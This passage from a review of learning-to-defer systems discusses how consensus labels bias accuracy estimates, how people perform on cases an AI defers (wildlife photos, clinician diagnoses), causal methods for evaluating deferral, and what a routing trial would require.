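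In medicine, the true label is often a majority vote, and the voters may include the experts whose accuracy the researchers want to measure. Suppose three readers each decide whether a lesion is malignant. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If their majority vote becomes the true label, a reader is marked wrong only when both colleagues contradict her, which happens in 16% of cases. Her measured accuracy is therefore 84%.

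A classifier that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the readers', would have a measured accuracy of only 74%, because the majority is wrong in about 10% of cases. The reader appears to be 10 points better than this equally good classifier because her own vote helped to set the label. A router trained on these records would defer far too often. Excluding the reader from the consensus, as Mozannar, Lang and colleagues describe, removes this advantage.

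Chaoyang may have a similar problem. The pathologist who agrees with 99% of the labels probably had a large part in setting them. If so, the other two pathologists' figures of 87% and 91% mostly measure how often they agree with that colleague, even when the colleague is left out of the pool.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, each labelled by at least five volunteers. The paper treats the volunteers' consensus as the true label, so the consensus is 100% accurate by definition, while individual volunteers are about 96% accurate. On a sample that specialists had also labelled, the volunteers agreed with the specialists 96% of the time. The consensus labels may therefore be wrong about as often as individual volunteers are, and the most doubtful labels are likely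 to be on the hard images that a system defers.

### How people perform on deferred cases

Bondi and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on how people handle deferred cases. A model classified photographs as containing an animal or not, and deferred the 1% on which its score was least conclusive. The researchers chose 80 of the deferred photographs, half of which the model had classified correctly, and showed them to 198 online participants.

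The participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs when they got no information about the model. The volunteers' 96% came from different people and mostly easy images, so the gap doesn't show that deferral made people worse, but it does mean that a person's overall record is a poor guide to her accuracy on the cases a router will send her. The router needs her accuracy on those cases, but someone with 1,000 past answers would have only about ten on photographs like these.

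People and the model also tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. By a rough calculation, people with these success rates would get 59.6% of them right. Deferral would then raise accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the deferred 1% of photographs, or 0.02 points for the whole system.

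Telling participants only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a hard case and concentrated more. Showing them its prediction lowered their accuracy overall. On the photographs the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time.

A deferral message can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Several physicians had established the true diagnoses from the patients' charts.

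Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. In the AI cases, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the other 134, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced its wrong predictions and a few of its correct ones. The table gives percentages for the conditions on which the model deferred or would have deferred.

| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments (false positives) | Missed treatments (false negatives) |
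|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 40 | 31 |
| All predictions shown | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| Model defers | 55 | 41 | 42 |

When the model deferred, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the model's wrong predictions. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, they missed 11 more than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

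The result has limits. All the cases without AI came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change. The clinicians were also answering a survey, without the pressure of a ward. And the model usually deferred on only some of a patient's conditions, whereas a router that hands over a whole photograph gives no partial answer. Seeing predictions for the other conditions may have drawn the clinicians' attention away from the deferred ones.

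Even so, the study undermines the assumption that people answer the same way after a deferral as they would otherwise. Most tests of deferral rely on this assumption because they combine people's old answers with a model's. Suppose a clinician caught 69% of the conditions that need treatment in her archived cases, but catches 58% once she knows the model has deferred. A router trained on the archive would send cases to her instead of leaving them to a model that catches 63%, and more patients would go untreated than if the model had decided.

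Neither experiment involved a choice among several people. A dermatologist who knows that the system sends her suspected melanomas might start to diagnose melanoma more often, and the studies can't rule this out. Bondi and colleagues leave open how to adapt the workflow and instructions when several experts could take a case.

### Measuring the effect when only one party answers

Once a router is running, the service records an answer only from the person it chose. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) evaluate deferral the way a medical trial evaluates a drug. They define the effect of deferring a case as the difference between two potential outcomes: whether the model's answer would be right and whether the person's would be.

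If the service can also run the model on the deferred cases, it can observe this difference directly. Suppose it deferred 200 cases, and the experts were right on 150 while the model would have been right on 130. Deferral then raised accuracy on those cases by 10 percentage points. The service can't make this comparison for the cases that the model kept, because it doesn't know what an expert would have answered.

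Sometimes no case has both an expert's answer and the model's. An outside auditor may not get to see the model's predictions for deferred cases, or a hospital may want to know what changed when a model took over cases that doctors used to read. Palomba and colleagues then use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below the deferral cutoff, because these are nearly alike except for who answered them. If experts are right on 78% of the cases just above the cutoff and the model is right on 72% of those just below it, deferral raises accuracy at the cutoff by 6 percentage points. The method assumes that accuracy would change smoothly across the cutoff if experts answered the cases on both sides, and likewise if the model did.

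The effect at the cutoff is not the policy's average benefit, because deferral should help most on cases far from the cutoff, where this method can't measure it. Under the optimal rule, the effect at the cutoff equals the minimum gain that justifies a consultation. If the service sets that minimum at 2 points and the effect at the cutoff is 6, it should defer more cases.

Palomba and colleagues assume a single expert. In principle, the same comparison works between two dermatologists, using cases on which the router rates them almost equally. But three experts and a classifier form six such pairs, and ten experts and a classifier form 55, so each pair may have very few near-ties. A service could instead assign near-ties at random, which would lower accuracy only slightly and provide a fair comparison of the pair on those cases.

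The framework also assumes that the result of one case doesn't depend on where the system sends the others. But if extra referrals tire a radiologist, they affect her accuracy on every later scan, and a case-by-case comparison misses part of the harm.

### Trials and deployments

A search found no prospective trial or live deployment of a system that routes cases among named clinicians. In 2021, Bondi and colleagues wrote that models that defer to people were not yet widely used. Palomba and colleagues list more recent applications but don't describe any of them as choosing among several experts. These include a system that scores sleep stages and leaves some cases to physicians, a pilot that classifies disorders with a language model, and a credit-scoring model that flags its own uncertainty.

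A trial could randomly assign each case to the router or to the clinic's usual way of allocating work, with the same staff on duty for both. People who took no part in the decisions would need to provide true labels for all cases, including those the classifier answered alone. The trial would also have to be large, because many of the gains in earlier sections are only one or two percentage points. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 cases in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. That figure holds only if the cases are independent. If a few clinicians read most of the cases, their individual habits would affect many results, and the trial would need more cases and more clinicians.
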